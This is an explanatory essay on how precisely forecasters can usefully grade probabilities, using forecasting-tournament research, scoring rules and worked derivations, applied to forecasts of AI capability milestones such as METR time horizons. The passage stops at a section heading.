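# Fine-grained probability forecasts for unprecedented AI capability milestones

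## What is a calibrated, fine-grained probability forecast?

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0% and 100%. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time. Her forecasts are fine-grained if she distinguishes between nearby numbers, such as 10% and 12%, rather than just between "likely" and "unlikely". Most of what researchers know about such forecasts comes from geopolitical events such as elections, wars and treaties. In recent years they have also collected forecasts about artificial intelligence, including capabilities that no AI system has yet shown.

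For example, someone might have asked in May 2026 whether METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, would publish an estimate before 1 January 2027 that some system can complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. METR estimates how long each task takes an expert, then fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%. In May 2026 the longest was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

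Suppose one forecaster answers "unlikely" and another answers "12%". What does the second answer add?

The most obvious gain from using numbers is that writer and reader understand the forecast the same way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) that an expert who calls an escalation "unlikely" may mean 10% or 40%. The meaning also shifts with the subject: to most people, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds higher than "a good chance" of rain. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful landing at the Bay of Pigs at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better than 30%.

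A number also lets us score forecasts for accuracy, average several people's forecasts, and weigh the harms and benefits of a decision by their probability. But giving a number doesn't show that the second forecaster could tell 12% from 10% or 15%. She may have a reason for choosing 12%, or she may have picked a number that looks careful.

A *grade* is one of the distinct probability values that a forecaster uses, so someone who answers only in multiples of ten percent has eleven grades. A *bin* is a range of probabilities treated as one. In 2015, the US National Intelligence Council recommended a scale of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each covering one bin. *Coarsening* means replacing every forecast in a bin with a single value, usually the midpoint. With seven bins of equal width, the lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, so coarsening turns both 2% and 12% into 7%. Researchers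 have coarsened real tournament forecasts to see how much less accurate the forecasts become.

### How a tournament works

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments among five university teams from 2011 to 2015, which the Good Judgment Project (GJP) won. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of GJP data, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

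A forecasting tournament starts from a written question with a deadline. One of IARPA's questions was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. IARPA wanted questions that would have a clear answer, generally within a year, and avoided events it thought less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

Each question needs a *settlement rule*, the text someone later uses to judge it yes or no. The Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* uses a rule from the forecasting platform Metaculus, under which the answer is yes if METR estimates during 2026 that a model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. The question is therefore about what METR will estimate. METR warns that it may skip some models entirely, so a model could have the ability and the question could still settle as no.

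Careful forecasters read such rules closely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland estimates the probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, 2030 or 2040. The institute that awards the prize accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since its publication, so a yes by 2027 would require a solution published by the end of 2025. Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% reflects the two-year rule much more than any view about AI.

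In the GJP's tournaments, a question stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked. A forecast stood until its author replaced it or the question closed. The organisers scored the forecast standing on each day, which rewarded people who moved early in the right direction. They averaged the scores over questions and ranked the forecasters on a leaderboard. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same group, so forecasters had reason to answer only when they expected to beat that median.

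At the end of each year, the GJP named the top 2% of its forecasters *superforecasters* and put them in teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept their accuracy over hundreds of questions, two years in a row. If their results had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now has 60 superforecasters on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), alongside more than 330 experts on AI, economics and policy. Some of the superforecasters come from the IARPA tournaments, and others earned the title later from the company Good Judgment Inc. They earned it by forecasting geopolitics, so the title doesn't establish whether their skill carries over to AI.

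### Calibration and discrimination

Imagine three forecasters who each answer the same 20 questions. Five of the 20 events happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Number of questions | Events that happened | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 25% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Omar | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Omar | 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Lena | 1% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Lena | 80% | 10 | 4 | 40% |

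*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Ruth gives the overall frequency every time, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone tell which events to prepare for. Moore and colleagues describe a similar weather forecaster, who says 50% every day in a city where it rains on half of all days.

Ruth lacks *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Papers on forecasting often call this "resolution". Omar has some discrimination, since four of the five events that happened were among the questions he gave 40%, and he is also perfectly calibrated. Lena sorted the questions exactly as Omar did, but her probabilities are much too extreme. The events she gave 1% happened ten times as often as she forecast.

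The GJP's forecasters were close to well calibrated, and unlike Ruth, they used the whole probability scale. On average they gave 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Moore and colleagues found that the errors were largest at the very top of the scale. Forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time, but forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time, so in that range a higher forecast meant the outcome was less likely.

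### Scores

Calibration and discrimination both feed into a single score. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it does not.

Lower is better. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened:

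Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The log score is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | −0.01 |

The last two rows compare forecasts of 10% and 1%. If the event happens, the 1% forecast does only a little worse on the Brier score, which cannot go above 1. Its log loss is twice as large, and log loss has no upper limit, so a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. The choice of score therefore matters a good deal for rare events, because it determines how much the difference between 10% and 1% counts.

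Omar's average Brier score over the 20 invented questions is 0.165, Ruth's is 0.188 and Lena's is 0.249. Lena would have scored better by copying Ruth's forecasts, even though Lena could tell likelier events from less likely ones and Ruth either could not or did not try.

Publications do not always report Brier scores on the same scale. The original version adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for every possible outcome, so its scores for yes/no questions are twice those of the version that counts only one outcome. Mellers and colleagues define the score the original way, but the figures in their worked example, 0.16 and 0.36 for a 60% forecast, count only one outcome.

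The Brier score and the log score are both *proper scoring rules*, so a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. If she believes an event has probability p but reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p. The expected log score is also best when q = p.

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, both thought an AI system was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% and used the log score to work out how much credit each would earn, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit on Christiano,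 because 16% is twice 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit on Yudkowsky, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%. Christiano could not have calculated this if both had said only "unlikely". AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, though commenters under the post disagreed about whether the result met the exact terms. Christiano had also warned that neither man had thought very carefully about the question, and that observers could reasonably change their trust in either of them very little.

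### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for small probabilities. An increase of one percentage point doubles a 1% risk, but hardly anyone would act on the same increase from 50% to 51%. *Log-odds* correct for this by taking the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
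| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |

In log-odds, the change from 10% to 1% is about as large as the change from 1% to 0.1%. Going from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% changes them by 0.70. A scale of whole percentages is therefore very fine near 50% and rather coarse near 0% and 100%.

Log-odds also show how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a new test result is ten times as likely if a milestone will be met as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, this result adds 2.3 to the forecaster's log-odds, whatever her starting probability. It raises a probability of 50% to 91%, or one of 1% to 9%.

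### Why new AI capabilities are a hard case

Everything so far depends on having many settled questions. One outcome is very weak evidence about a 12% forecast, because neither result would show that 12% was wrong. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, set out the sceptical view that for one-off events we can never tell, in any quantitative sense, whether a guess of 60% was better than a guess of 40%.

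Aldous and Bruss work out a simple model of why some people do better than others at betting. Two people with different probabilities for an event, say 20% and 30%, bet at the midpoint, and each stakes more the further that price is from her own probability. If neither errs systematically in one direction, the more accurate one comes out ahead on average, by an amount proportional to the difference between their mean squared errors. This holds even though nobody ever observes the "true" probability, but a single bet can easily go to the worse forecaster. The model leaves out probabilities close to 0% or 100%, where forecasts of unprecedented events often lie and where squared error is a poor measure of how serious a mistake is when the stakes are high.

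Forecasters need settled questions both to learn calibration and to show it. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's long-running study, published in 2005, stayed overconfident, and Moore and colleagues note that those experts had no training with probability scales and did not get prompt, clear feedback. The GJP gave its forecasters regular scores and gave some of them an hour of training, which roughly halved their overconfidence over the following year. The average participant answered 65 questions, which is not many when they are spread over a dozen grades. In the invented table, one more event among the ten questions that Omar gave 10% would have doubled the frequency to 20%.

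AI milestones produce far fewer outcomes, and more slowly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. A forecaster may wait years for that one result, whereas a GJP question took a few months. When asked whether the question about the Millennium Prize Problems was harder to forecast than others, Mayland replied that he would have a better answer in 2030 or 2040. A forecaster also can't start by counting how often such things have happened before, as she might with elections or ceasefires. The count is zero for a level that no system has reached, so she has to find a substitute for it.

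## How fine a grade have tournament forecasters been able to use?

Forecasting tournaments use questions whose outcomes become known, which AI milestones lack, so researchers can use them to check whether fine distinctions between probabilities are informative. Many foreign-policy analysts assume that they aren't. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. On this view, an analyst who writes "likely" loses no information, because a number would only express a gut feeling.

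Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this view on GJP data. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes/no questions between 2011 and 2015, leaving out anyone who made fewer than 25 forecasts in a tournament year. Then they made the forecasts vaguer and measured how much worse the scores became.

### Rounding the forecasts

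They divided the probability scale into bins of equal width and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. When a forecast fell on a boundary, such as 50% with two bins, they picked a side at random. They then compared Brier scores before and after rounding. If rounding raised a group's average score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, the loss on that question was 25%.

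The numbers of bins match the ways US intelligence reports express uncertainty. A phrase like "we judge" implies only that a statement is more likely true than false, which gives two bins. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence give three. These levels are meant to describe the quality of the evidence, but analysts often also use them for probability. The official scale from "remote" to "almost certainly" gives seven.

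All the tournament's forecasters answered in numbers, so the study shows what numerical forecasts lose when someone makes them less precise. People who thought in words from the start might perform differently. Comparing verbal and numerical forecasts directly would be hard because, as Friedman and colleagues point out, an analyst with "high confidence" might mean 70% or 90%, and no one could say which to score.

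They also used the question, rather than the individual forecast, as the unit of analysis. When hundreds of people forecast the same election, they are all right or wrong together, so the 888,328 forecasts amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence. For each group of forecasters, the researchers calculated the percentage loss on each question, then took the mean and median across questions.

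| Group | Original Brier score, mean / median | Loss with 7 equal bins, mean / median | Loss with 3 bins, mean / median | Loss with 2 bins, mean / median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 0.153 / 0.121 | 1.9% / 1.2% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 / 0.162 | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15.0% / 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 / 0.032 | 40.4% / 10.2% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 562.0% / 141.7% |

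Two or three bins are clearly too few for everyone, including untrained people working alone. With seven equal bins, the median loss for untrained individuals was 0.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Superforecasters lost 10.2% at the median and 40.4% on average.

### Where the large losses come from

The superforecasters' average loss looks large partly because it is a percentage of a very small number. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0001. With seven equal bins, her forecast becomes 7.1% and her score becomes 0.0051, which is about fifty times as bad. If another forecaster gives 32% to an event that doesn't happen, her forecast becomes 35.7% and her score goes from 0.102 to 0.128, which is 25% worse. But in Brier points, the second loss is five times as large as the first. A few questions on which everyone was rightly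 almost certain can therefore raise the average percentage a lot, so the median is the safer figure to use.

*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports separate results for forecasts of 5% or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed. Rounding these forecasts into seven equal bins made the superforecasters' scores 6,512% worse on average. With these forecasts left out, the superforecasters' median loss was still 7.6%, so near-certain forecasts at the last minute don't explain the whole effect. The earlier version covers 764,448 forecasts on 288 questions, so its figures don't match the article's exactly.

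The official scale of 2015 also has seven bins, but they are unequal, and "remote" stops at 5% instead of about 14%. Using this scale instead of seven equal bins reduces the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%, and the median from 10.2% to 1.7%. The main difference is that an event they considered nearly impossible now gets a value near 3% instead of 7.1%. Most of the loss with seven equal bins therefore seems to come from having no good value for very unlikely or very likely events, and much less from having only seven values.

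The new scale has a drawback, because narrower bins at the ends mean wider ones elsewhere. In the draft, rounding forecasts to it made scores worse on 72% of questions, compared with 68% for seven equal bins, though the average loss was smaller with the new scale.

The article also reports the losses for each of the seven equal bins. The upper half of the scale mirrors the lower half, since giving an event a 10% chance of happening is the same as giving it a 90% chance of not happening.

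| Stated probability | All forecasters, mean / median loss | Superforecasters, mean / median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–14% | 3.4% / −0.5% | 85.8% / 32.2% |
| 15–28% | 4.3% / 3.7% | 16.2% / 12.1% |
| 29–42% | 2.3% / 2.2% | 7.0% / 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% / 1.1% | 1.8% / 1.0% |

The minus sign in the first row means that rounding slightly improved the typical score. With the log score, the median improvement is larger, at 7.5%. Many forecasters were overconfident at the ends of the scale, so moving their 0% forecasts up to 7.1% reduced the penalty when they were wrong. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the total. Superforecasters didn't benefit, because rounding removed real information from their most extreme forecasts.

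The small losses in the middle row of the scale, by contrast, don't show that forecasters can't tell 45% from 50%. Even if 45% is exactly right, replacing it with 50% makes the expected Brier score only about 1% worse.

One result in the draft is less encouraging for the 12% forecast in the previous section. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts between 5% and 20% to the bins of the 2015 scale made them about 8% more accurate on average. The article gives this breakdown only for equal bins, so the result could be due to the smaller data set or to where the boundaries happen to fall. Still, it is a reason not to assume that superforecasters' skill near 1% extends to distinguishing 10% from 12%.

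### Counting usable bins

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins forecasters can use. They rounded the forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on, and at each step they used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether rounding still tended to make scores worse. They call the smallest number of bins with no detectable loss *B\**. For example, a forecaster with a *B\** of 8 has detectably worse scores when her forecasts are rounded to seven bins, but not when they are rounded to eight.

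For the average question, B* was 6.1 bins, and it was above seven for 42% of questions. For the average superforecaster, B* was 11.3, though superforecasters varied a good deal (the standard deviation was 5.6). The average for all individuals, according to the draft, was 3.8.

A high B* can mean that a forecaster makes many useful distinctions, or just that she is good at recognising events that are almost impossible, so 11.3 isn't quite a count of the probability levels superforecasters can distinguish. For example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever says 1% or 50% uses two grades, but with enough forecasts her B* would be around 50. Dividing the scale into equal bins would keep worsening her scores until there were about 50 of them, because only then would a bin have its midpoint at 1%.

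Friedman and colleagues also tried a version of the rounding test that avoids this problem by replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its bin instead of the midpoint. According to their draft, this reduced the losses for most groups, but they remained statistically significant. The main finding therefore holds, but because B* uses midpoints, the eleven bins probably overstate how many levels superforecasters can tell apart in the middle of the scale.

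Another weakness of the figure for questions is that each question has only one outcome. Suppose everyone gives an event between 1% and 5%. Any rounding upwards makes every score worse if the event doesn't happen, which gives the question a high B*, and makes every score better if it does. Neither case shows whether the people at 5% knew something different from the people at 1%. In the draft, how much a question's estimates varied and how far the average forecast was from 50% together accounted for 61% of the variation in B* between questions.

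B* also depends on the number of forecasts. It marks the point at which a test stops detecting a loss, and a test with more forecasts can detect smaller losses. Two equally skilled people will get different values if one answers 30 questions and the other answers 300. So an average of 3.8 for individuals doesn't prove that most people can use only four grades, because many may not have answered enough questions for the test to detect more.

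In the article's data, 49% of the forecasts people chose were multiples of ten percentage points, another 25% were other multiples of five, and about a quarter were other values, such as 1%, 12% or 97%. Mellers and colleagues counted how many different values each forecaster used in a year. The averages were 22, 30 and 30 in the second, third and fourth years, compared with 21 for someone who uses every multiple of five and nothing else. They also describe an earlier test in which rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest ten points made those forecasts significantly less accurate, and conclude that superforecasters could reliably make at least 12 distinctions.

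These results show that good forecasters lose accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to seven equal bins or to steps of ten points, so seven equal categories are not enough for everyone. But the tests don't establish that single-point steps are useful across the scale. No result here shows that events given 12% happen more often than events given 11%, and it would be hard to find out with so few forecasts at such values.

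Fine-grained numbers could also help forecasters keep track of small updates, even if the last digit of any one forecast means little. Friedman and colleagues imagine an analyst who gives a policy a 30% chance of success and then receives a weak piece of good news. She can move to 32%. If she thinks in words, the news is too weak to change "unlikely" into "even chance", so she may ignore it and later pieces like it. Over several months, these small changes could add up to a large one. This seems plausible, given that frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in the GJP, but the rounding test doesn't measure this benefit.

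### What helps people use more grades

Friedman and colleagues ran regressions across 1,821 forecasters to find out what was associated with a higher B*. They sorted the possible causes into skills an organisation could develop in its staff and traits it would mostly have to hire for.

General forecasting skill had a large effect. A forecaster whose median Brier score was one standard deviation better than average had about 1.6 more usable bins. Forecasters who had answered more questions also had more usable bins, by about 1.1 per standard deviation, but the researchers say they can't tell whether this came from practice or from the larger amount of data.

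The evidence on training and teamwork is stronger, because the GJP assigned people to both at random. The hour of training, which covered topics such as base rates, common biases and how to extrapolate trends, added about 0.7 bins. Working in a team added between 0.4 and 0.5. These are the effects that remain after the regression accounts for each person's Brier score. Training improved Brier scores too, so its full effect on the number of usable grades is probably larger.

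Superforecasters could use about seven more bins than others of the same measured skill and age. Also controlling for the number of questions, training, teamwork and similar factors reduced the difference to 5.6 bins. These factors, including the amount of data superforecasters supplied, therefore explain some of their advantage but not most of it.

Education, numeracy, abstract reasoning, resistance to misleading first impressions, and enjoyment of difficult thinking made no detectable difference to how many grades a forecaster could use. Removing all of these traits from the regression lowered the share of variation it explained by only 0.002. Mellers and colleagues report that better forecasters did score higher on tests of intelligence and numeracy. But among people with equally good Brier scores, the more numerate ones had no more usable grades than the rest.

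The researchers measured how often each person gave a number that wasn't a multiple of ten, expecting that people who used finer numbers would lose more accuracy from rounding. In the article's regressions, the estimated effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. A habit of writing 37% instead of 40% is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster can tell the two apart, and the forecaster's record is a better guide to whether to take the extra digit seriously.

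### Adding noise instead of rounding

Equal bins are too coarse near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points can be a very large change in confidence. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a blog post on how to measure fineness, therefore proposes working in log-odds. It also replaces rounding with random noise, for two reasons. Rounding can improve a score by luck, as when 75% becomes 77% and the event happens, which makes results from small sets of forecasts erratic. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast to 50%, which helps any forecaster who is worse than chance.

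The noise test converts each forecast to log-odds, adds a random amount, converts the result back to a probability and computes the log score. It averages the score over many repetitions, and increases the noise until that average is noticeably worse than the original score. The reasoning is that if a small amount of noise worsens the score, the forecasts must have contained fine distinctions, and if only a large amount does, they were already coarse.

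On real data, forecasts from prediction markets were finer by this measure than forecasts from surveys, and those on Metaculus were finer still. Forecasts on PredictionBook, a website where people record their own predictions, differed slightly but noticeably from those on Metaculus, and the two curves overlapped for much of their length. Sets of forecasts with better original scores also tended to look finer.

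One reader of the post objected that "noticeably worse" needs a definition, since the answer depends on how much loss is acceptable. Another imagined an urn with 52 marbles. Alice saw 17 red ones go in, so she puts the chance of drawing red at 32.69%. Bob picks the same number arbitrarily. Any method that uses only the stated probability and the outcome has to treat the two forecasts alike, though only Alice has a reason for her decimals.

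A third reader proved that adding more noise lowers the expected log score whatever the forecasts are. The author had hoped for this because it makes the curves smooth. The serious problem is that the score falls by the same amount whether or not the event happens. Take a forecast of 12%, whose log-odds are −1.99, and let the noise add or subtract 1 with equal chance. The forecast becomes either 27% or 4.8%. If the event happens, the average log score falls from −2.12 to −2.17. If it doesn't, the average falls from −0.13 to −0.18. Calculated from the unrounded scores, the drop is 0.054 in both cases.

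The difference between the log scores for "yes" and "no" is the log-odds of the forecast. Noise that averages zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged, so it must lower both scores by the same amount on average. The expected loss therefore depends on the stated probabilities and the noise, but not on the outcomes.

With the log score, then, the test can't be used to distinguish informative digits from meaningless ones. Outcomes affect the result only if one compares the loss with the original score, which is available without adding noise. The similarity between Metaculus and PredictionBook may reflect how people on the two sites spread their forecasts over the scale more than how much they knew.

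The Brier score doesn't have this defect, because the effect of noise depends on the outcome. The same noise improves the Brier score of a 12% forecast by 0.055 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.023 if it doesn't. But as readers of the post noted, the Brier score doesn't worsen steadily as noise increases for every set of forecasts. For now, the rounding test is still the better evidence on fine grades, despite its faults.

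### Longer forecasts and other subjects

The average forecast in the article came 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how useful fine grades are over several years, but they report generally consistent results across the horizons they had. The 2015 draft gives the figures, using seven equal bins and excluding the near-certain forecasts of the last two weeks before closing.

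| Group | Days before closing | Original Brier score, median | Loss, mean | Loss, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | up to 29 | 0.073 | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| All forecasters | 83 or more | 0.158 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | up to 29 | 0.007 | 741.5% | 40.7% |
| Superforecasters | 83 or more | 0.052 | 10.3% | 5.6% |

On forecasts made three months or more ahead, rounding reduced forecasters' accuracy by only about 1% overall, and neither the mean nor the median loss was statistically significant. Superforecasters still lost some accuracy, but far less than on short-term forecasts.

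The percentages make this decline look steeper than it is, so they are weak grounds for concluding that fine grades would be worthless after a few years. Superforecasters had a median Brier score of 0.007 on short forecasts and 0.052 on long ones, so the same loss in points is a much smaller percentage at the longer horizon. Multiplying the median score by the median percentage loss gives about 0.003 points in both cases. This calculation is crude, because the two medians can come from different questions, but it suggests that superforecasters' fine distinctions may have improved their scores about as much at three months as at three weeks. Results at these horizons are only weak evidence about a forecast for 2030.

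The subject of a question seems to have mattered less. Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics, and these categories did little to predict B*. The topics in the draft included technology. But IARPA preferred questions that could be answered quickly and clearly, which rules out most questions about capabilities that might arrive in one year or in twenty.

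The forecasters weren't typical either. They were volunteers, 83% of them men and 74% American, and more than half had done postgraduate study. The study kept only those who forecast regularly. Education had no detectable effect on B*, so schooling may not matter much for how fine a grade people can use, but willingness to keep answering questions and revising the answers might. An AI researcher who fills in a survey once doesn't get the practice or feedback these forecasters had.

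Friedman and colleagues write in the accepted manuscript that findings from one field do not directly translate into another. They argue that geopolitics is an unusually hard case, so success there is encouraging for fields such as medicine, law and climate science, where analysts often have better reference classes and base rates. This argument doesn't apply to AI capabilities that no system has shown, because forecasters of those have even less to start from than forecasters in geopolitics.

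## When does a finer grade carry information, and how much evidence would show it?

A rounding test measures how much accuracy one group of forecasters lost on one set of questions. Whether rounding should reduce accuracy at all depends on how closely the forecasts match how often the events happen. A forecaster might use every number from 60% to 70%, and someone might replace them all with 65%. If the events she gives 70% happen 70% of the time, rounding makes those forecasts five points too low. But if they happen only 66% of the time, and the events she gives 60% happen 64% of the time, 65% is closer to the truth than either of her numbers. Rounding then makes her more accurate, even though she correctly sorted the likelier events from the less likely ones.

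### The cost of coarsening

Call her stated probability f and the event's true probability q. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)², and only the second part depends on her forecast. If m is the mean of her forecasts in the bin, replacing f with m changes the expected score on one question by

(m − q)² − (f − q)² = 2(fq − mq) − (f² − m²).

Over the whole bin, f² − m² averages to the variance of the forecasts, Var(f), which measures how widely they are spread. The average of fq − mq is the covariance, Cov(f, q), which is positive if q tends to be higher where f is higher. So

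average change in Brier score = 2Cov(f, q) − Var(f).

A positive change means that rounding made the forecasts worse. The *within-bin slope*, b = Cov(f, q)/Var(f), is the number of points the true frequency rises for each point she adds to her forecast. The change equals (2b − 1)Var(f), so rounding hurts only when b is above one half. When b is exactly one half, the events she gives 70% happen 67.5% of the time, midway between her forecast and the rounded 65%.

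The table shows this for forecasts spread evenly from 60% to 70%, when 65% is right on average. The last column shows the advantage she would have over always forecasting 65% if she first moved her forecasts towards 65% by the ideal amount.

| Slope | True frequency at 60% / at 70% | Change in Brier score from rounding | Advantage over 65% after ideal shrinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% / 70% | +0.00083 | 0.00083 |
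| 0.7 | 61.5% / 68.5% | +0.00033 | 0.00041 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% / 67.5% | 0 | 0.00021 |
| 0.3 | 63.5% / 66.5% | −0.00033 | 0.00008 |
| 0 | 65% / 65% | −0.00083 | 0 |

With a slope of 1, readers can take her numbers at face value. Between one half and 1, she exaggerates the differences, but readers still do better with her numbers than with 65%. Between 0 and one half, readers need to shrink her numbers toward 65% before using them. At a slope of 0.3, for example, they should read her 70% as 66.5%. But they can estimate the slope only from a long record. At a slope of 0, the finer numbers add no information.

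The slope can also be negative. At the overconfident top end of the GJP data, it was −1.2 between forecasts of 95% and 100%.

Nobody observes q, but an outcome of 1 or 0 equals q on average, so the covariance of forecasts with outcomes estimates their covariance with q. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) derived the formula in this form for weather and climate forecasts. Meteorologists usually split the Brier score into three parts, which reflect the event's overall frequency and the forecasts' calibration and discrimination. Many calculate these parts after sorting the forecasts into bins. The paper shows that the parts then don't add up to the original score, and that the gap is twice the covariance within bins minus the variance within bins.

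Stephenson and colleagues tried this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score before binning was 0.19, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The two extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer and shrank towards zero as the bins narrowed. The paper left open whether binning always makes the score look worse, but the slope shows that binning improves the score whenever the covariance is less than half the variance.

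The formula doesn't cover the main GJP rounding test, which used the midpoint of each bin instead of the mean. Moving a correct forecast of 1% to the midpoint of 7.1% raises the expected squared error by about 0.0038, even if the forecaster draws no distinctions within the bin.

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the slope is 1 and the loss is the variance. If her forecasts are spread evenly over a bin of width w, the variance is w²/12. We can also express the loss as a percentage of 0.167, the expected Brier score of someone who spreads calibrated forecasts evenly over the entire scale.

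| Width of bin | Cost of rounding | Share of a Brier score of 0.167 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.5% |
| 14.3 points (seven bins) | 0.0017 | 1.0% |

These losses are tiny. Doubling the bin width quadruples the loss, so most of the benefit of using numbers comes from the first few divisions of the scale. Going from seven bins to twenty would improve this forecaster's score by less than 1%, even though all her distinctions are correct.

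### Very small probabilities

The Brier score treats an error of one percentage point the same way everywhere on the scale. The log score doesn't. If the truth is q and the forecast is f, the expected loss in log score is

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table compares three errors of 0.9 percentage points.

| True probability | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
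| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.00008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |

Under the log score, reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% gives an expected loss about 40 times as large as the same 0.9-point error near 50%. Reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% gives about twice that loss. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the general rule that, for small errors, the expected loss is half the squared error multiplied by a penalty factor. This factor is 2 at every probability for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. The log factor is 4 at 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

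Whether forecasters should try to distinguish 0.1% from 1% depends on how forecasts are scored, and ultimately on how bad it would be to confuse the two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how much an average Brier score can hide. In its example, 50 questions are about events with a 50% chance and 50 are about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the others, and scores about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves her score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, which gives her an average of about 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although the first could have warned people of every rare event.

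The log score gives more weight to rare events, but evidence about them accumulates no faster. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance. There is a 37% chance that none happens, and in that case a forecaster who said 0.1% for each gets a better log score than one who correctly said 1%. If each event instead has a 0.1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none happens. Seeing none of the 100 events happen is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under 0.1% as under 1%.

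### How many settled questions it takes

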